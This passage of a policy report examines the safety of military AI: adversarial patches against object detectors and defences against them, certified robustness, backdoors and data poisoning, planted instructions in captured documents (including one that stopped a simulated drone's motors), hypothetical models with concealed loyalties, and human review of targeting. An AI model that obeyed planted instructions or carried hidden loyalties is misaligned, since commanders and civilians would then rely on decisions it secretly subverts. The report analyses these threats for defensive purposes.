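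That drop is encouraging, but the volunteers were not trying to fool anything. An enemy could choose the position, angle and size of a patch to fool a particular weapon. However, patches that work from many angles tend to be conspicuous, and Braunegg and colleagues found that software could flag many of them as anomalies without prior examples.

### How well do the defences hold?

A patch defence typically tries to find the suspicious area and cover it before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94,000 images containing patches. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 on how well it found people, with false alarms lowering the score. The table shows how five of the defences performed with 11 detectors against patches meant to hide people.

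| Defence | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 5 |
| NutNet | 77 | 56 |
| PAD | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 47 |
| SAC | 61 | 21 |
| Zmask | 57 | 6 |

The worst score matters more to a commander than the average, because an enemy will look for the combination of patch and detector that works best. With no defence, the worst score is the weakest detector's average across attacks. NutNet, the best defence overall, still fell from 77 to 56.

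PAD's record shows why a good result on one test can mislead. *PAD* (2024) reports cutting the success rate of attacks on APRICOT photographs to 2.27%. In the later benchmark it did well on digital images but took about 30 seconds per image, too long for most weapons. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, several other defences outperformed PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them. In a weapon, that error could hide a civilian from the software that checks whether anyone is nearby.

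Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, did less damage than conspicuous ones. Undefended detectors still scored above 70 against them, but the six defences examined in detail raised those scores by at most 13 points, compared with 11 to 43 points against conspicuous patches.

Training on hostile examples helped, provided the examples were varied. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection and tested them on two kinds of patch left out of the training. On one kind, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, but another defence's rose only from 18 to 22. Retraining is worthwhile, but a force can't assume that it will work against a new kind of attack.

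An enemy who knows how a defence works can also design attacks to get past it. Such attacks succeeded against several of the defences, including SAC, while PAD held up fairly well. Armed forces should assume that the enemy has this knowledge, since captured drones will reveal the software. The photographic tests were also done at distances of only a few metres. Attacks weakened with distance, but someone hiding a tank from an aircraft can use a much larger pattern.

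### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Some researchers have tried to end this contest by proving that no small change to an image can alter a model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any image classifier. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common label. The label is certain to stay the same if an attacker changes the image by less than a radius R:

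R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The most common label appears with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28:

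R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the most damaging shift possible. With two labels, a change of size d leaves the leading label with a share of at least Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. A change of 0.3 leaves at least Φ(0.68), or 75%. At 0.64, the guarantee ends because the share could fall to 50%, a tie.

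The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can therefore change one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each, which a person would hardly notice.

A patch can change an image by far more than the certified radius. The APRICOT patches typically filled about 2% of the image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 1,000 pixels, or 3,000 values for red, green and blue. Changing each value by half its range moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √3,000, or about 27, which is more than 40 times the certified radius.

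The guarantee also does not cover a dummy tank, because nobody has altered the picture, which accurately shows an object built to look like a tank. If the model labels nearly every noisy copy "tank", the dummy gets a large certified radius, because the formula measures whether the answer is stable, not whether it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives every image the same label and so would earn a certificate every time.

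They also show that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, and that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. A weapon could therefore hold fire whenever the radius is too small, but it shouldn't treat a large radius as permission to fire.

Certificates also require a lot of computation. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 93%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at the same noise level. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises to about 1.6. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that a small chance of a false certificate remains. Running the copies in parallel saves time if the weapon can carry the hardware.

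More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of ordinary images and certifiably right on 49%. For a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 44% and 12%. Later methods improved on these results, mainly by removing the noise from the copies before classifying them.

Researchers are also replacing random noise with more realistic variation. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes a defence for radar image classifiers that generates artificial views of a scene, classifies each one and combines the results. It resisted attacks better than ordinary smoothing with the same number of classifier runs, although generating the views required extra computation. This is closer to what a weapon needs, but a good dummy tank would also look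 like a real one from a new angle.

### Several sensors

A dummy that fools a camera may look cold to a thermal sensor or give the wrong radar return. Suppose a dummy passes a camera check 80% of the time, a thermal check 50% and a radar check 30%. If the checks are independent and the weapon fires only at targets that pass all three, it fires at the dummy in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12% of cases.

Requiring all three sensors to agree protects against wrongful attacks but also makes it easier for the enemy to stop lawful ones. If a disguise defeats the sensors at those same rates, at least one will fail to recognise a real tank in 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 93% of cases, and the weapon will hold fire. The rule is usually right for a weapon hunting tanks near a town, but a gun defending a ship needs a different one, perhaps agreement between two of the three sensors.

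A drone can check for false satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with its own motion sensors and with landmarks below. A sudden jump of 400 metres is easy to reject, but a gradual shift may stay within the motion sensors' normal error, so landmarks are the better check on a long flight. Ships and civil aircraft generally broadcast their identity without cryptographic proof, so a weapon should treat the broadcast as unverified and compare it with the vessel's or aircraft's speed, size and route.

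### Poisoned data and concealed loyalties

*Data poisoning* means corrupting the examples a model learns from. A crude attack lowers the model's accuracy, and ordinary tests may reveal the drop. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a marking on a vehicle or a phrase in a message. *DASH* notes that attackers design backdoors to preserve the model's standard performance.

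Passing tests on random examples is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger occurred in one image in a million, 10,000 random test images would have only a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

Controlling what goes into the model is better. Developers can record who collected and labelled each image, restrict who may change it, and have a second team relabel a random sample. If 1% of the labels are false and the second team recognises every false one, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only one label in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to 3%. For the most sensitive models, a force could train a second version on data from a different supplier and investigate cases where the two disagree. A public model downloaded as a starting point needs the same scrutiny because the armed force did not control its training.

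A *concealed loyalty* to a person, company or state is a broader danger than a single trigger. A targeting model with such a loyalty might help a coup or overlook one country's vehicles. The people who train the model could build in the loyalty themselves, so their own records are not enough to rule this out. Outside inspectors need access to the training data, the model and its instructions.

Testers can look for a concealed loyalty by giving the model pairs of situations that are identical except for a name, nationality or date. A consistent difference in its responses would be suspicious, but the testers have to guess which detail matters. Inspecting the model's internal workings may help, though current methods can't guarantee that it has no hidden aims. Limits enforced by separate software are more dependable. They would stop a disloyal model from attacking outside its area, but it could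 still choose badly among permitted targets or hold fire at a critical moment.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, insider threats and tampering by adversaries. The resulting practices will apply to contractors. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. They point out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January memo that "speed wins". Checking the origin of training data is slow, so it is an obvious candidate for cuts.

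### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text. If it summarises captured documents, an enemy can plant an instruction in them to ignore reports from a certain village or to mark a building as cleared for attack. The model may follow this instruction as if its operator had written it. In the *Agentic Harness* experiments, a planted instruction of this kind led a model to stop a simulated drone's motors.

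Training a model to ignore instructions that an adversary has planted in text helps, but it is safer to design the system so that obeying them does little harm. One model can read the untrusted text and fill in a form with a date, a place and a type of object. Ordinary software then rejects anything that doesn't fit the form, and the model that advises the commander never sees the original text. No model that reads outside text should be able to issue a command, change a no-strike list or send a message without a separate check.

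This separation blocks instructions but not false information. An intercepted message that falsely reports a school is empty would still fit into the form. The form therefore has to include the source of each claim, so that an analyst sees "enemy radio message, unconfirmed" and not just "school empty".

Mathematical guarantees do not yet help much against deception. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies a model's answers against changes to the image but not to the accompanying text, and calls for new methods to cover both. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel values, because changing one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

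The U.S. Army wants AI agents that respond automatically to attacks on its networks, but an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. Each agent should have access only to the systems it needs.

### SABER and testing in the field

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the attacker often controls the data and knows how the model works. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER aims to build a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

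DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the 24-month programme. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, a similar round against drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model, although an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

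In DARPA's SABER programme, the test ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge.

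SABER does not appear to have published any results. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so the work may run into 2028. Until results appear, nobody outside the programme can say whether the laboratory figures overstate or understate the danger. Dust and distance might defeat many patches, but an enemy could get better results by combining a patch with jamming than by using either alone.

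Existing tests of AI models won't fill the gap. *RedPhys* (2026) observes that standard red-team tests mostly check whether a chatbot produces harmful text and do not systematically cover attacks on a machine's perception of physical scenes. *White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian software research into defence, adds that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is active.

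The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require AI in weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", but it doesn't specify which attacks or how resilient the AI must be. Given the gap between average and worst scores in the patch tests, a manufacturer could claim compliance by choosing an easy test. Another clause may prove more useful because it would require a weapon to report promptly to its operator on the quality and sufficiency of its data. An operator could then learn that two sensors disagreed before approving a strike.

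### When the enemy knows the rules

If a weapon follows the law by holding fire near hospitals, ambulances and people who surrender, an enemy can exploit this restraint by imitating them. Human soldiers face the same trick, but they may become suspicious after the first time and warn others. A thousand drones running the same software will all respond the same way until someone updates it.

International law forbids some of these tricks and allows others. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*, which means inviting the adversary to trust that the law of war protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. The article allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. The protocol has separate rules on protective emblems and human shields.

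| What the enemy does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Puts up a dummy tank | This is a lawful ruse. |
| Pretends to surrender, then shoots the soldiers who approach | This is perfidy if it kills or injures someone. |
| Paints a red cross on an ammunition depot | This is misuse of an emblem, even if nobody is hurt. |
| Dresses fighters as civilians only so that drones will ignore them | This is probably not prohibited perfidy unless they use the disguise to kill, injure or capture someone. |
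| Parks a missile launcher among civilians to deter an attack | This is the use of human shields. |

It is less clear how Article 37 applies when the only "adversary" deceived is a machine, which has no trust to betray. But if fighters fake surrender to get past an armed robot and then kill the soldiers relying on it, they have betrayed those soldiers' trust, and the purpose of the rule suggests treating the act as perfidy.

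Article 51 forbids using civilians to shield military targets, but it also provides that a violation does not release the other side from its obligations to civilians. The missile launcher remains a lawful target, but the rules on precautions and proportionality still apply. Lawyers disagree about how to treat people who shield a target voluntarily. A weapon could hardly tell whether people near a target had volunteered, so it should count them as civilians and refer the question to a person.

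The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A weapon that holds fire on a fighter convincingly posing as a civilian therefore complies with the law, even though the enemy benefits.

Making a weapon more suspicious of protective emblems can endanger the people those emblems protect. Suppose 50 vehicles in an area display red crosses and 30 of them secretly carry ammunition. A weapon that learned to disregard the emblem would destroy the 20 real ambulances along with the 30 false ones. If analysts instead tracked where the vehicles went, they might identify 21 of the false ambulances and wrongly flag one real one. A person could then examine those 22 vehicles for evidence of what each was doing. Nine false ambulances would escape notice in exchange for sparing the real ones.

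Armed forces can reduce the benefit of such tricks without weakening the protection. A drone that holds can keep watching the vehicle while it waits for an answer, so the enemy gains only a delay. The hold should cover only that vehicle, not the whole area. Commanders can also watch for unusual increases in holds. If about 5 in every 100 targets normally trigger a hold and the rate in one district suddenly rises to 40 in every 100, someone there may be staging them. Commanders should then investigate rather than automatically relax the rules.

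Keeping the exact triggers secret helps for a while, but the law is public, and an enemy can learn much of the rest by watching what the drones ignore. Designers should therefore prefer evidence that is hard to fake. A missile can easily broadcast an airliner's identity signal, but it can't move like an airliner while skimming the sea at 900 km/h. A ship's gun that gives more weight to the flight path than to the broadcast can defend the ship against that missile and still hold fire for a real airliner.

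## Human approval as a safeguard

Many of the safeguards described so far leave the final decision to a person. A hold or a referral helps only if the officer who receives it can tell a sound attack from a mistaken one. If the officer approves whatever the system proposes, someone is accountable for the attack, but the attack is no safer.

### What a real check requires

Approval is a real check if a bad proposal would probably get a different answer from a good one. For that, the person approving needs:

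- *Time* to examine the evidence behind a recommendation.
- *Independent information*, meaning at least one source the machine did not use. Officers who saw only the outdated file on the school in Minab had nothing to correct it with.
- *Understanding of the system*, including what it measures and where it tends to fail.
- *Freedom to refuse* without harming their career or having to justify a refusal more fully than an approval.

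An armed force can use its own records to partly test whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors. If an audit finds that 10% of the machine's proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 1% of all proposals catches at most one error in ten. Without the audit, a 1% rejection rate could mean either that the machine is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus climbed along a recognised air route towards Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

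The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, because the system held the right data but did not label the aircraft an airliner.

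The crew made most of the errors. An operator associated the aircraft with a military code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport and picked up another aircraft's reply. He looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Others began calling the aircraft an F-14 fighter, and a sailor reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", people's unconscious tendency to fit evidence to the attack they expect.

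The display design made these errors easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read changing numbers on a small display and work out whether they were rising. The system had also given the aircraft a new track number. One later explanation for the false report of a descent is that someone called up the old number, which by then belonged to a different aircraft.

The ROE encouraged early self-defence. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired back. The United States then stressed to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for the first shot. Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* therefore had to judge hostile intent. The aircraft kept approaching without answering his ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners did not use. The investigation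 concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had.

Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. He told his superior that he intended to fire on an F-14, and the superior approved, on condition that he warn it first. But the superior was relying on the identification made by Rogers's own ship. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and had judged it was not a threat, but his assessment did not reach Rogers before the launch.

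The crew would have done better to trust the recorded altitude over what their colleagues were saying, so this was not a case of automation bias, or trusting the machine too much.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects. Its crew can approve each shot or set it to fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

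On 23 March 2003, an air-defence battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry identifies several causes. The battery's system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification equipment also failed to reply, probably because of a power fault that its crew did not know about.

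The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also faulted the ROE, which allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile but did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for one.

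On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby, which gave crews time to check a target before firing. Then the radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a shot.

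In the second case, the machine produced a false missile track, and people failed to anticipate what the automatic mode would do. That human error defeated a restriction meant to keep people in control. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

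The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Patriot's error rate, two friendly aircraft lost or about one in 20,000 sorties, would have looked excellent in a test. But with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, a crew had good reason to doubt any single alarm, particularly one for a weapon Iraq was unlikely to use.

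### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

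People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the task was harder and when they had done badly during practice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects it. Few people were at the top of that scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

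Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only rounds where the AI's advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

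This is encouraging and is some of the first direct experimental evidence from military participants. But the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and the adjustment may not have removed all the benefit of being better at the task. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, a doubtful figure that would suggest too little trust is a bigger problem than too much. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected to have AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with advice in four rounds out of nine), so it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who is already right has no reason to switch after correct advice, and counting that as rejection would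 greatly inflate the figure.

Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. The description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to test results is sensible, but it makes officers vulnerable to a manufacturer that exaggerates them. People also made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite.

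Both experiments probably understate the problem in targeting because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer reviewing an AI-generated target list sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also didn't test whether people overlook a danger because the system raises no alarm. The cadets study AI as part of their education, so they may not be typical of military users. The Pentagon's main targeting software now has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

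### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known allegation that human approval was a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

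The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues argue that the reports of decisions made within seconds are probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under its rules of engagement. If so, much of the responsibility shifts from the reviewing officers to the commanders who set those levels.

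The accounts may be partly compatible, because the military described what its procedures required and the officers described what they did. Records of when each reviewer opened and approved a file could help resolve the disagreement, but Israel has not published them. The reported check of the target's sex would also have been very weak, because it could catch a woman wrongly marked as a male fighter but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name.

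The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argues that a twenty-second assessment is too short for meaningful control. The law sets no minimum review time, and twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a warship already under observation is still alone at sea. But a reviewer can establish who a person is in that time only if someone else has already identified them and the reviewer has good reason to rely on that identification.

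### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender in the record.

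Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She said the person making the final decision often lacks enough information, time or ability to challenge the system. Witnesses warned that AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while the person remains formally responsible for it.

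Mysyshyn gave Ukraine as an example of AI reducing decision times from hours to minutes. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. Arithmetic supports her concern. If one operator supervises 12 drones and each requests a decision every six minutes, two requests arrive every minute. If a proper answer takes one minute, the work needs two operators working without breaks, even when the requests are evenly spaced.

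The testimony was mostly a warning from researchers and advocates, and it included no measurements of how long American reviewers spend on each target. But the Pentagon's own plans clearly show the pressure on them. In its 2023 strategy, the Pentagon sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI.

### How much review can a staff provide?

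The number of reviewers needed depends on how quickly proposals arrive and how long each one takes:

reviewers needed = targets per hour × minutes per target ÷ 60

Suppose a system proposes 60 targets an hour and a headquarters has four reviewers.

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers needed for 60 an hour | Targets four reviewers can check in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 24 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 60 |
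| 1 minute | 1 | 240 |
| 20 seconds | 1, busy a third of the time | 720 |

If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and four reviewers each need ten minutes to review one carefully, 36 unreviewed targets accumulate every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 288 are waiting, which would take the four reviewers another 12 hours. Their commander can add reviewers, slow the system down, or let them spend less time on each target. The last option has no immediate drawback, and the record still shows that a person approved every strike, even though the reviews were shorter.

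For Lavender, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the disputed review time. One officer working 40 hours a week could review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each in just over five weeks. At ten minutes each, the work would take about three years.

AI can also remove checks that nobody had formally identified. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit that used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work that software does better, but any of them might have noticed a mistake. A force that saves so much labour could use some of it for review.

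### Remedies

*Forced delay* is the simplest remedy. Software could keep the approval button locked for, say, three minutes. A delay helps when better information is likely to arrive, as it probably would have for the Tornado. It would have helped Rogers less, because his crew kept giving him wrong information. A bored reviewer may also spend the three minutes on other work.

A *blind second review* would do more to make the reviewers' judgments independent. The second reviewer receives the images and reports but not the machine's label or the first reviewer's verdict. If each reviewer misses 20% of bad targets and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second reviewer can see the first verdict and copies it half the time, they miss 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%. Blind review roughly doubles the labour, and two people looking at the same outdated photograph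 will still make the same mistake.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would be a sensible minimum, provided the source is also recent and did not supply the AI's data.

*Displaying contrary evidence* means showing reviewers the best reason to doubt a target next to the recommendation. On the *Vincennes*, a large display reading "climbing, on an airline route, civilian code" might have been enough. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs make people question the output and check it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The warning should therefore be short and specific, because reviewers will soon stop reading a warning about possible civilians if it is the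 same for every target.

A *cap on tempo* limits how many targets a system may propose. With four reviewers and ten minutes per target, the cap would be 24 an hour. Of these remedies, a cap addresses the staffing problem most directly, because a faster machine can't shorten each review. It also reduces military effectiveness the most, since some targets will escape before they are reviewed. Commanders could lose fewer targets by applying the cap to planned strikes on buildings and exempting support for troops under attack. An officer outside the strike team should control the cap, because the team would be tempted to raise it whenever a queue forms.

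Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would avoid automation bias in those decisions, but armed forces would lose tools that might catch human mistakes like those in Kunduz. Blind review and a cap seem a better choice for strikes planned hours ahead, if armed forces will pay for the staff.

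None of these measures protects an officer who refuses to approve a strike. To do that, commanders would have to stop judging reviewers by how many strikes they approve, and investigate doubtful approvals as seriously as doubtful refusals. They could also insert a few false targets in a training version of the system to see whether reviewers reject them. An officer who knows that the next target may be a test has a good reason to look closely and an accepted excuse for refusing.

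### When delay costs lives

Air defence is the hardest case for human approval. Suppose a ship detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, which leaves about 83 seconds before impact. If each attempt to shoot the missile down takes 35 seconds and succeeds 70% of the time, the ship can make two attempts, and the missile gets through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Waiting 20 seconds for human approval leaves time for only one attempt, which raises that figure to 30%.

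If a hit kills 37 people, as on the *Stark*, the delay leads to about eight more deaths on average for each real attack (0.21 × 37 = 7.8). Preventing one disaster like Flight 655 would save about as many lives as the delay would lose in 37 such attacks. But this comparison favours delay only if the extra 20 seconds would reveal the mistake, and the *Vincennes* case shows that they might not.

The argument for speed is strongest where little else could be mistaken for the target. Ramos, the former Ranger who opposes machines making lethal decisions in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from limited air-defence roles to ground operations and cities. The need for speed in shooting down missiles therefore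 does little to justify rapid approval of strikes on houses, where a ten-minute review rarely endangers the attacker.

Even in the air, targets can be hard to identify, as the cases of the airliner and the two allied jets show. When there is no time to review each shot, people can decide in advance when to switch on automatic fire and which tracks it may engage. In 2003, commanders could have let the Patriot batteries fire immediately only at tracks that matched missiles Iraq was known to have, and required a call to headquarters before firing at anything else.

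## How limits are set and tested before a weapon is fielded

When a weapon has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, people have to set its limits in advance and find out how reliably it stays within them. Armed forces do this through legal review, approval by senior officials and testing. For example, the U.S. Army might want a loitering munition that searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval.

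### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. American policy requires a similar review. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires.

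Lawyers can answer these questions about a rifle largely from its design. But whether the Army's munition is indiscriminate depends on how often it mistakes a bus or a crane for a launcher, and that rate may differ between an empty desert and a port. The reviewers therefore need test results, and their approval should state the conditions in which those results hold.

Even a careful legal review covers only a weapon's normal or expected use, so a commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully. Governments review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews.

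### Two senior reviews

The Department of Defense requires two additional policy reviews for many autonomous weapons. The first comes before formal development, which for a major programme begins at a decision point called Milestone B. The second comes before *fielding*, or making the weapon available for operational use. Prototypes count as fielded if troops use them in operations, so calling the munition an experiment would not avoid the review.

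| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the capabilities they need to exercise it. | Demonstrations show that they can exercise it with the actual controls, doctrine and training. |
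| Testing | Plans are in place. | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action. |
| Faults | The design minimises failures and their consequences. | Engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and a monitoring scheme is in place. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed the full review. |

In the first review, the officials also verify that the munition is designed to stay within its time and area limits, and that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. The list for the second review includes neither check, so the officials would have to rely on test results to learn whether the finished munition behaves as designed.

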